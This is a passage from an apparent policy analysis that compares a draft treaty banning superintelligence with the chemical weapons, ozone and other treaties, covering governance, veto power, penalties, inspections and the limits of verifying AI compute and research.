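**Purpose tests or lists.** Like the chemical weapons convention, the superintelligence draft combines a general ban with specific limits that inspectors can check. It forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build it. The general ban is harder to apply to AI because the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of destroying humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. Tests for lesser dangers are also immature. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice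 make a weapon. Inspectors would therefore depend on the compute limits much more than chemical inspectors depend on their lists.

Small bodies act quickly, but the World Heritage Committee's record does not show that they act well, and the autonomous weapons talks show how a veto can stall a negotiation. The superintelligence draft combines a very small body with a veto. Its director's emergency power partly solves this, although the draft does not say that the director may only tighten limits. The ozone treaty's two-thirds vote is a possible alternative, but Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept it for AI, where being outvoted could mean giving up a military advantage.

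An AI treaty would probably have to rely on industry experts, as the ozone panels do, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge. It would therefore need strict rules on conflicts of interest. Alibaba, Tencent and other companies contributed to the World Internet Conference's proposal, a role that tobacco companies would not be allowed in tobacco control. Public-interest groups have less secure access. Javadi reports that the drafting committee for the Council of Europe's AI convention excluded NGOs at Washington's request, although 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in wider discussions. The superintelligence draft would give whistleblowers anonymity, protection from retaliation and asylum, which is another way to hear from insiders.

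**What follows a breach.** The superintelligence draft has a quicker version of the ozone treaty's gradual penalties. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware or call for sanctions. But a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical weapons convention, any party may demand a surprise inspection. The draft also lets any state take "protective actions", up to military strikes on data centres, on evidence it considers credible. These are supposed to be a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards, again by consensus. A strike on a Chinese data centre would therefore need less prior approval than a surprise inspection of it. Scher and colleagues say that spelling out the threat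 makes it a better deterrent, but misreading the evidence would do far more harm than anything in the treaty record.

### Where the comparison with older treaties fails

In most of the older bodies, well over a hundred members have something to regulate, such as ships, heritage sites or smokers. Only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. Negotiators would have fewer parties to persuade, but a vote among 190 governments would achieve little if either the United States or China stayed away. Many more people can use or modify strong models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's upper limit, many of them with openly released weights (the numbers that make a model work), which no treaty can recall.

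*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to clear science, available substitutes and money for poorer countries. Experts still disagree widely about how dangerous AI will become, and there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model. Rivalry over AI is also much stronger, because CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an agreement would mean asking the United States to give up its lead, and China would suspect it of hiding one. Governments that feared AI as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s might accept intrusive inspections anyway, as Finke assumes they would.

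Secrecy makes inspection harder. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, but outsiders can detect a training run only through its buildings and electricity use. Under the superintelligence draft, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data for monitored runs, the information a competitor would most like to steal.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 advanced chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. Chips that securely reported their own use would help, though they could take two to five years to develop. Research is even harder to verify, because a new method might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Under the draft, governments would interview former AI researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Washington objected in 2001 that biological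 inspections would expose secrets, and American AI companies could make the same objection with far more money at stake.
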